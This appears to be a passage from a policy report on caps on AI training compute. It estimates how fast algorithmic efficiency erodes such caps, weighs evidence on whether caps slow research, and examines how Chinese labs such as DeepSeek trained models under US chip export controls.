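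Distillation and better data may explain much of the measured progress. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the methods behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds a gain that large hard to explain by changes in network design, because the two models' designs look fairly similar. But developers have spent billions of dollars selecting, writing and generating better training data.

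Under a cap, the catch-up rate applies to capabilities that larger models already have. If a company had trained a 10^26 model before a 10^24 cap took effect, developers could study that model and perhaps distil it, and might match it quickly. The frontier rate is a better guide to capabilities that no model has yet reached, because there is no larger model to copy. Catch-up would probably slow after some years, as developers ran out of things to learn from the large models built before the cap.

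### Progress in 2026

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. The 2024 study, by contrast, attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the previous decade's improvement to larger training runs. The two claims cover different periods, and the study measured only how well models predict text. But larger training runs also seem to have become less important, because capability kept rising in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

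Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, added that many had used far less and that people often overestimate the company's training compute, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If outsiders have also overestimated the training compute of recent models in general, they have probably underestimated algorithmic progress. For example, an analyst who thinks a model took 10^26 FLOP when it took 3 × 10^25 misses a threefold gain in efficiency.

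METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, though compute may still have contributed to progress in both periods.

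METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, mainly by helping human researchers, though other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. In August 2025, MIRI judged that existing models were not good enough at research to matter much under a cap. That judgement now looks out of date.

The 1.9 estimate warrants caution because the tests contain tasks that are easy to check, and progress on less clearly defined work may be slower. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Outsiders also have to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version. McCandlish defended the removal by saying the evidence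 could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Doubling the pace of capability gains can far more than double the yearly saving in compute. The *Rosetta Stone* figures allow a rough illustration. In them, capability usually rises 0.55 units a year, with about 0.3 from methods and 0.25 from larger training runs. If the total rises to 1.9 times that, or about 1.04 units, and larger runs still contribute 0.25, methods have to supply 0.79. The yearly saving then goes from sixfold to *e*^(0.79/0.168), or about 110-fold. If the total rises to only 1.3 times the usual gain, near the low end of what METR considers plausible, the saving is about sixteenfold. These are not estimates for Anthropic, whose mix of compute and methods may have been different.

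### How long a cap holds

These rates set a clock running on any cap. If a capability takes *C*₀ operations today, a cap allows *C*, and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, the number of years until a developer can reach the capability without breaking the cap is

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*C*) / ln *g*

For a model that takes 10^26 operations today, the waiting times are as follows.

| Fall in required compute per year | Years until it fits under 10^25 | Years until it fits under 10^24 |
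|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6× | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 20× | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Tightening the cap gains less time than one might expect, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the cut. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, each tenfold cut in the cap delays that capability by about fifteen months.

A regulator who wants to hold capability constant, rather than delay its growth, has to lower the cap by a factor of *g* every year. The next table starts from a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Its last column shows how long sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could go undeclared under the MIRI draft, would take to do a training run at the cap in force after three years.

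| Fall per year | Cap must halve every | Cap after one year | Cap after three years | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 days |
| 60× | 2 months | 1.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 5 minutes |

Miotti's treaty would have governments review the thresholds at least once a year. If they did so only once, developers could by the end of the year reach capabilities that had needed *g* times the cap at the start of the year. Regulators could allow for this by setting the cap *g* times lower than they thought necessary, but if *g* were sixty rather than three, the lower cap would also rule out many harmless models.

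The formula assumes that *g* is constant, but the evidence is against that. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Progress in pretraining has been uneven too. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from an older design to the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the gains they measured at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale.

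The savings may also be smaller in small training runs, which makes the last row of the table especially doubtful. That row implies that a five-minute run could produce a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train. The 2024 study offers no compelling evidence that today's methods let very small models match much larger ones, and its data contain no direct example of a saving even half as large as the 22,000-fold saving it extrapolates.

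### Which proposed caps would bind in 2026

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of 10^27 FLOP, the cap in *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, so the cap would not have stopped them. The version in *Keep the Future Human* also counts data preparation and inference, so a heavily used model could come closer to the limit. The cap might still affect future plans, because training compute doubled about every six months for most of the deep-learning era. At that rate, a developer at 10^26 FLOP would reach 10^27 in about twenty months.

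The 10^25 limit that Koopmanschap and Barten list would probably have stopped some frontier models but not others. Anthropic has said that many of its models used "far less" than 10^26, so their training runs could have been above or below 10^25.

The 10^24 FLOP cap in Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft would almost certainly have constrained every leading developer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, was among the most efficient of its time, yet Epoch AI estimates that it took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The best models of 2026 are far more capable. Even if the compute needed to match DeepSeek's model fell only threefold a year, it would have dropped to about 10^24 FLOP by December 2026. A 10^24 cap adopted now would therefore rule out new frontier models but perhaps allow new ones as good as the best open models of a year earlier.

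Kaplan's disclosure also means that some of the most capable models of 2026 may fall below California's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, depending on which operations Anthropic included in its count.

### Telling the effect of a cap from the trend

By October 2026, METR's researchers had found Anthropic's models improving almost twice as fast as before, with no acceleration in training compute to explain it. Governments had not capped training compute. If they had done so in October 2025, many people would have concluded that the cap had driven the company to find better methods. A rise in capability per operation under a cap, or even an acceleration, would therefore not by itself show that the cap had caused it.

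The trend already reflects some pressure to economise, because chips are expensive and a developer that gets more from each one can spend the savings on other research or on serving customers. A cap would add to that pressure.

Nobody knows the earlier rate precisely enough to detect a cap's added effect. If efficiency rose fivefold a year before a cap and fifteenfold a year after it, both rates would fall within Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50. A change might also not show up in public data. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in the newsletter thezvi that Anthropic's acceleration is much harder to see without its unreleased models, and a company under a cap might have new reasons to keep its best methods and models secret.

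Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how well their capability scale could detect a sudden acceleration. When all models began improving twice as fast, their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But in simulations without any acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average.

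## Whether a cap speeds or slows research into efficiency

Nobody has observed AI research under a binding cap, so most of the evidence comes from how researchers found better methods while compute was plentiful. A cap on training run size would give developers more reason to look for methods that need less compute, and it would free chips and staff for experiments. But it would also rule out the large runs that some methods depend on.

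At first, a cap would free few chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 10 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Moving that 10 per cent to experiments would increase experiment compute by about 11 per cent. The effect would grow with time, because the supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and under a cap no developer could use the new chips for bigger training runs.

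### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total number of operations needed to train all the models in the original paper's experiments. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips. The researchers who invented the transformer, for example, trained their models on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

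| Innovation | What it does | Operations | Chips, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | network design | 4 × 10^19 | less than 0.1 |
| ZeRO, 2019 | saves memory when many chips train one model | negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | speeds up a central step of the transformer | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, 2022 | divide compute between model size and training text | 1.05 × 10^23 | not known |
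| Multi-token prediction, 2024 | trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | not known |

Nine of the 36 used negligible compute. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers didn't have to train a whole model to check that the result was as good. They did need many chips for a short time.

A cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2 would have excluded only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The hardware limit matters even less than that proportion suggests, because nearly all the innovations it excludes are methods for training one model across many chips, which a developer with eight chips would not need.

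Multi-token prediction used the most compute of any innovation on the list, with all its experiments together taking less than 4 × 10^23 operations. The MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 operations per training run would therefore not have stopped any of the 36 innovations, although inspectors would have had to approve the larger runs.

However, the older innovations understate how much compute research now takes. Only one of the fifteen from before 2022 took more than 10^22 operations, compared with seven of the eight from 2024. All eight took more operations than GPT-2. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the operations needed rose about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4) and the hardware about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels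 might slow progress.

This rise may partly reflect habit. Researchers with more chips ran bigger experiments, and nobody knows how many of those researchers could have managed with less. On the other hand, published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later work that confirms a method at full scale. The list also excludes post-training and anything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret.

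The study counts innovations without weighting them by importance, which is its most serious limitation for predicting the effect of a cap. The transformer counts as much as a slightly better way to split text into tokens. If a few methods account for most of the progress, a cap's overall effect depends on whether it affects those few.

### Methods that work better in larger runs

Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design, by training small versions of both. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, an early transformer's advantage is 352-fold. By their estimate, all the innovations they reviewed produced a total gain of about 3,360-fold, and two methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run account for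 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

The second of these methods is the Chinchilla rule for choosing a model's size. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on making the model larger. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the model and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results in the range Kaplan's team tested and diverge in larger runs. Developers restricted to small runs would have had trouble noticing the mistake in the 2020 rule, but it would also have done them little harm.

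These are bold extrapolations, because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's, and small errors in the measured trend could greatly change the 352-fold figure. The study also did not cover reinforcement learning. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that reinforcement learning may depend on scale too, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before a developer can reward it for success. But some methods, such as filtering out poor training text, seem to help small runs more than large ones.

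*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example that shows what a cap would do. In it, a new method is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If the advantage grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute, that factor is (4/1.1)^(1/5), or about 1.29. This gives the following advantages at other run sizes:

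| Operations in the run | Efficiency relative to the old method |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.66 |
| 10^20 | 1.1 |
| 10^22 | 1.8 |
| 10^23 | 2.4 |
| 10^24 | 3.1 |
| 10^25 | 4.0 |

For methods like this, a cap reduces effective compute by more than it reduces training compute. A developer that would have trained with 10^25 operations but has to stop at 10^23 loses a factor of 100 in training compute. The method's benefit also falls from 4 to 2.4, so effective compute drops from 4 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^23, a factor of about 170.

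A cap could also prevent researchers from finding the method. Below about 4 × 10^19 operations, the new method is worse than the old one, and a researcher who tried it once at that size would probably drop it. But no seriously proposed cap is nearly that low. Under a cap of 10^24 operations, researchers could see most of this method's advantage, and would miss only methods that become better in still larger runs. They can also test a method at several small sizes and notice that the gap is shrinking. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage this way, though they already knew what to look for.

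Estimates of how much a fixed scale would slow progress depend on the baseline. Forethought, using an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, compares a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 with the 155-fold gain that the same innovations would have brought if runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency would then have doubled about every thirteen months instead of about every seven. At those rates, a capability that needs a hundred times the compute a cap allows would become possible under the cap after 7.2 years instead of 3.9. Forethought infers that a hard cap on training runs would work better than MIRI assumed, so governments would have less need to restrict research.

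Davidson expects a much smaller correction. He thinks companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which leaves their runs little time to grow between measurements. Even over a year, the difference can be modest. In another of his made-up examples, a company uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model that would have taken 10^26 with last year's methods, a gain of about 3.3-fold. If it had used only last year's 10^25 operations, the new methods would still have been worth 2.5-fold. Forethought's larger correction comes from measuring against a design that developers abandoned years ago, so eight years of growth in compute get counted as better methods.

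Davidson's reasoning is more relevant to a cap adopted now, because developers already have the transformer and would keep most of its advantage. They would lose the extra benefit from known methods as runs get larger, and any new method that works only above the cap. But Davidson takes the new methods as given and does not estimate how many of them researchers would have found without larger runs.

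### Can researchers make up for fewer experiments?

If a cap also reduced the compute available for experiments, a laboratory might compensate by hiring more people or choosing its experiments more carefully. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits research progress no matter how much of the other is available. At zero, researchers need them in fixed proportions.

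*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the companies responded strongly by using more compute per employee, which gave an estimate of 2.58.

They then tried a second version based on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Those models grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. They estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

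The gap between these two results has large consequences. Suppose labour and compute matter equally to begin with, and a cap cuts experiment compute to a tenth. The table uses the equation from the paper,

*F* = (½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *F* is research effort, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is labour. The middle row uses 0.61, a value that economists have used for substitution between different research tasks.

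| σ | Research effort with a tenth of the compute | Labour needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as much |
| 0.61 | 21% | no amount is enough; the most it can reach is 30% |
| 0 | 10% | no amount helps |

Neither estimate is solid, because both rest on only 27 observations, many with wages pieced together from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments use nine times as much compute as final runs. Because the assumed ratio is constant, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, and Whitfill and Wu admit that this could make their second result badly wrong. Their first result depends on how they calculated compute prices. When they used a different method,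 σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to imply complements instead of substitutes.

The second version implies that some caps would favour research. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is proportional to its research compute divided by the size of the largest run. If a cap holds the largest run fixed while the company keeps buying chips, that number rises every year. So even if nothing can replace these experiments, a cap on run size alone would not make them scarce.

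*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (2025) argues that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so progress could keep accelerating on the same hardware. There is no such gain in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because better methods improve the experiments and the largest model equally, leaving the experiments no closer to the frontier than before.

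### When AI does part of the research

Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024, before AI contributed much to AI research. AI has since made research labour far more plentiful, so σ now matters more. If labour can replace experiments, AI could make up for much of the compute that a cap takes away. If it can't, even thousands of AI researchers would be held back by the lack of compute for experiments.

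Newer work hasn't settled which is right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive and ask companies to publish how they divide their experiment compute. They expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as running a finished model faster, and least with new network designs. Some of the easily checked improvements are limited, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Under a cap, AI might therefore speed up efficiency gains only for a while, unless it also learns to improve the methods that need large experiments.

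Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. It did in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he warns that this figure is not a probability. The most important unknown was how fast efficiency improves. His model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments, so it shows what might happen under a cap if experiments were never the bottleneck.

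METR's investigation of Anthropic came closest to providing direct evidence. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident in this conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

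Anthropic was not short of chips. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions sceptics who point out that the company's spending on compute was growing faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but this doesn't show how much the researchers relied on a growing supply of compute for experiments. Because Anthropic gained AI labour and chips at the same time, its experience can't show whether one could replace the other.

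### Three things a cap could cover

A cap could apply to each training run, to all the compute a developer uses, or only to the compute for experiments. A laboratory with 10^27 operations a year for research and development might use a tenth of them for one final run and the rest for experiments, a split OpenAI reportedly made in 2024.

| Rule | Final run | Compute for experiments | Possible experiments as large as the final run |
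|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 9 |
| Each run at most 10^25 | 10^25 | 9.9 × 10^26 | 99 |
| Total at most 10^26 a year | 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 9 |
| Experiments at most 9 × 10^25 a year | 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | fewer than 1 |

The cap on each run and the cap on total compute both lead to a final run of 10^25 operations, but the per-run cap leaves eleven times as much compute for experiments. The per-run cap also creates the strongest incentive to improve efficiency, because the laboratory has plenty of chips but cannot lawfully use them to train a bigger model. It slows research only by ruling out the largest runs and the methods that depend on them. It could plausibly speed up the search for efficient methods, especially if it is high enough for researchers to test most ideas at a useful size.

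Under a cap on total compute, a laboratory has at least as much reason to seek efficiency as under a cap on training runs, because a better method also saves compute in experiments. But any compute it uses for experiments leaves less for the final training run, so research would probably slow down if σ is near the lower estimates. If the cap includes inference, it also limits how many AI systems can do research, which a cap on training runs would not.

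A cap on experiments slows research most directly but gives the laboratory the least reason to look for efficiency, because it can still build a larger model. In the example, the laboratory could move the operations barred from experiments into the final run, making that run nine times as large. Known methods that depend on scale would then become more valuable without any new research. Forethought also argues that larger runs make new methods harder to miss. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly that someone would notice.

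None of these caps would have stopped the nine innovations in Barnett's list that used negligible compute. To restrict those, a government would have to limit the number of chips, or the research itself.

Proposals from late 2026 to limit research compute also have to define what counts as an experiment. The estimate for OpenAI counts as an experiment any training that did not directly affect a model the company released. Under that definition, a developer could release the result of an experiment as a minor product and count the run as final. To prevent this, inspectors would have to judge what each run was for, which is much harder than counting its operations.

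## Chinese laboratories under chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling their best AI chips to China. No developer has yet worked under an agreed compute cap, so the Chinese companies that have trained models since then are the nearest thing to a test of how researchers respond when their compute is restricted. The comparison with a cap is loose, because export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy while their American rivals keep expanding. The controls also limit chips rather than training runs, so Chinese companies have less compute for experiments and for serving customers as well as for training the final model.

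### What the United States restricted

The 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both. For China, Nvidia made the H800, which did the arithmetic used in AI training as fast as an H100 but exchanged data less than half as fast. In October 2023 the US government dropped the data-exchange test, which banned the H800. Nvidia then offered the H20. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the H20 as less efficient for training but more efficient for running finished models.

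The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that August in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Jordan Schneider discussed the deal with two chip specialists in *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart* (2025). In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the faster H200.

Chinese companies could still rent access to chips they could not buy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, notes that in May 2026 the law covered chip sales but not remote access. It cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on banned chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Smugglers supplied other companies, and American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. By late 2026 the Commerce Department had tightened its rules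 on renting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and Zhipu AI had reportedly delayed new models for lack of chips.

It is therefore hard to say how much the controls constrained Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek, the company most often cited as proof that scarcity leads to invention, belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, before the controls began, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

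In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the compute shortage at Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as export controls. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Like the British and American navies of the 1920s, these companies would have had to economise even without restrictions.

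### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, its developers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report training it on 2,048 H800 chips. Their network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but they deployed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

Each server held eight H800s, connected by links that carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900. A slower network connected the servers. Some of DeepSeek's design choices reduced the effect of these slow connections, while others would have saved compute or memory on any chip.

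| Choice | What it does | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | avoids splitting each layer's arithmetic across chips, which takes constant data exchange | slow links |
| DualPipe | lets chips calculate while data is in transit | slow links |
| Routing to at most four servers | limits how far the data for each token has to travel | slow links |
| Mixture of experts | uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights for each token | general efficiency |
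| Multi-head latent attention | compresses what the model stores about earlier text to 70 kilobytes a token, against 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | general efficiency |
| 8-bit arithmetic | halves the memory that weights take up and speeds up calculation | general efficiency |
| Multi-token prediction | drafts an extra token at a time, which makes output 1.8 times as fast | general efficiency |

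The routing rule shows how closely DeepSeek fitted the model to the chip. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 256 experts in each layer, which DeepSeek could spread over eight servers. Each token goes to eight experts, and if these were all on different servers, its data would have to cross the slow network between servers eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers, so its data crosses that network at most four times, and faster links inside each server pass it on.

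This work diverted up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, or about 15 per cent, from training the model to moving data.

The full training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. This figure became famous, but it excludes the cost of research, staff and buying the chips. The programmer Simon Willison compared the run with that of Llama 3.1 405B, which took eleven times as many chip-hours (30.84 million) on about the same amount of text.

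Almost all of that factor of eleven came from the mixture of experts, which reduced the operations needed for each token. According to Zhao and colleagues, V3 needed 250 billion operations per token and the Llama model 2,448 billion, a ratio of nearly ten. (Over V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives 3.7 × 10^24 operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^24.) The remaining factor of about 1.1 means that DeepSeek got roughly a tenth more operations out of each chip-hour than Meta did, even though DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic can run up to twice as fast. The work on slow links mainly kept the restricted chip as productive as an unrestricted one.

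A shortage of chips is one reason to use a mixture of experts, but their price is another, and Google researchers applied the idea to language models as early as 2017.

### What the developers said about chips

In a July 2024 interview, available in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said that money had never been the company's problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more capability from limited resources, which supports the view that scarcity directed its research. But he traced multi-head latent attention to a young researcher who looked at how attention mechanisms were evolving and thought of designing an alternative. A team then spent months making it work.

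Liang estimated, 21 months after the controls began, that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. A factor of two came from model design and training, and another factor of two from less efficient use of data. Any efficiency gains that scarcity had produced in Chinese laboratories had not yet closed the gap with their rivals.

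Other Chinese developers have described the shortage as a handicap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI as saying that the gap with the United States may be widening.

### Did scarcity breed efficiency?

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that efficient designs have let Chinese firms build world-class models with much less compute. Besides DeepSeek's work, it describes how Alibaba saves memory by storing model weights in less precise formats, and how Moonshot AI uses such formats during training. Epoch AI suggests that a compute shortage might encourage this kind of work, because a company with small training runs loses far less when an untested method fails than a company with runs many times larger. Barnett, who found that many of the 36 innovations he counted took little compute, expects export controls to do little to slow algorithmic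 progress in China.

Amodei, who competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, thinks V3 followed the ordinary trend. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year. He also estimates that V3 was somewhat worse than the American models of a year earlier, by the equivalent of a factor of two in compute. Together, these estimates imply that a model following the trend would cost about an eighth as much as those American models, and he judges that V3's savings were no greater than that. He adds that DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, within a factor of two or three of the large American companies, and that the controls were "not the main factor" in its innovations.

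If Amodei is right about the chips, DeepSeek was not very short of compute, so V3 is poor evidence for either view. Later Chinese models are a better test, because by 2026 American laboratories had about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones.

Epoch AI doubts that scarcity gave the Chinese companies an advantage in research. Richer companies can run more experiments, and they pay young researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. The modern transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which had plenty of chips.

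### Comparing models with known training compute

Epoch AI publishes a capability score for many models, with an estimate of training compute for some of them.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 (speculative) | 130.0 |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.6 |
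| DeepSeek-V3, updated | China | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 136.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | China | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 141.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

The closest match is between Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which came out within two weeks of each other and took almost the same compute to train. Qwen3 scored nearly six points higher, although the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. But OpenAI designed gpt-oss to be cheap to run, so it uses about 5 billion weights for each token, against 22 billion in Qwen3. A developer who wanted the highest score with that much training compute would probably have chosen a larger network.

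DeepSeek's updated R1 came out three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and matched it with an eighth of the compute. But American companies differ from one another at least as much in how efficiently they use compute. Grok 3 took about ten times the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored lower.

The table also shows that the updated V3 beat the trend assumed in Amodei's argument. It came nine months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored higher and took about an eighth of the compute. At his fourfold annual rate, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of only 4^0.75, or about 2.8, in that time. The eightfold saving matches the sixteenfold yearly fall that Scher measured for developers catching up with a known capability, since 16^0.75 is 8. However, Scher's rate rests partly on Chinese models, so it can't show what those companies would have done with more chips.

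### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The gap seemed to be closing in mid-2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading open Chinese models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index. By September it was ninth, behind a new set of American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

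The newest estimates differ. In September, Mozilla estimated that open models were three to six months behind the frontier, according to Tom's Hardware. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware suggests that the overall gap could grow to nine months.

A gap measured in months depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose a Chinese model is 7 points behind on some index and American models gain a point a month. The Chinese model is seven months behind. If both countries' models start gaining two points a month, the gap will still be 7 points, but within a few months it will amount to a lag of three and a half months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scores 47 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Anthropic's best public model. Converting that 18-point gap into months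 requires knowing how fast American scores have been rising.

### The advantage of following

Chinese developers have trailed a leader whose products they could study, so their results reflect both the scarcity of chips and the benefits of imitation. Part of the benefit comes from distillation. In Senate testimony, Helen Toner (2026) describes Anthropic's finding that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect answers from its models. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that five firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

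Distillation is so valuable because it transfers the results of reinforcement learning, which now takes more than half of the compute at American companies. The leader's model must try a problem many times to find a good solution, which a follower can then use to train its own model. In one experiment, training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

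Distillation is only one way to benefit from a leader. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk calls the whole advantage of following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Followers can also read about methods that already work, hire people who have used them, steal secrets, or wait a few months and buy the same training tasks and data for much less.

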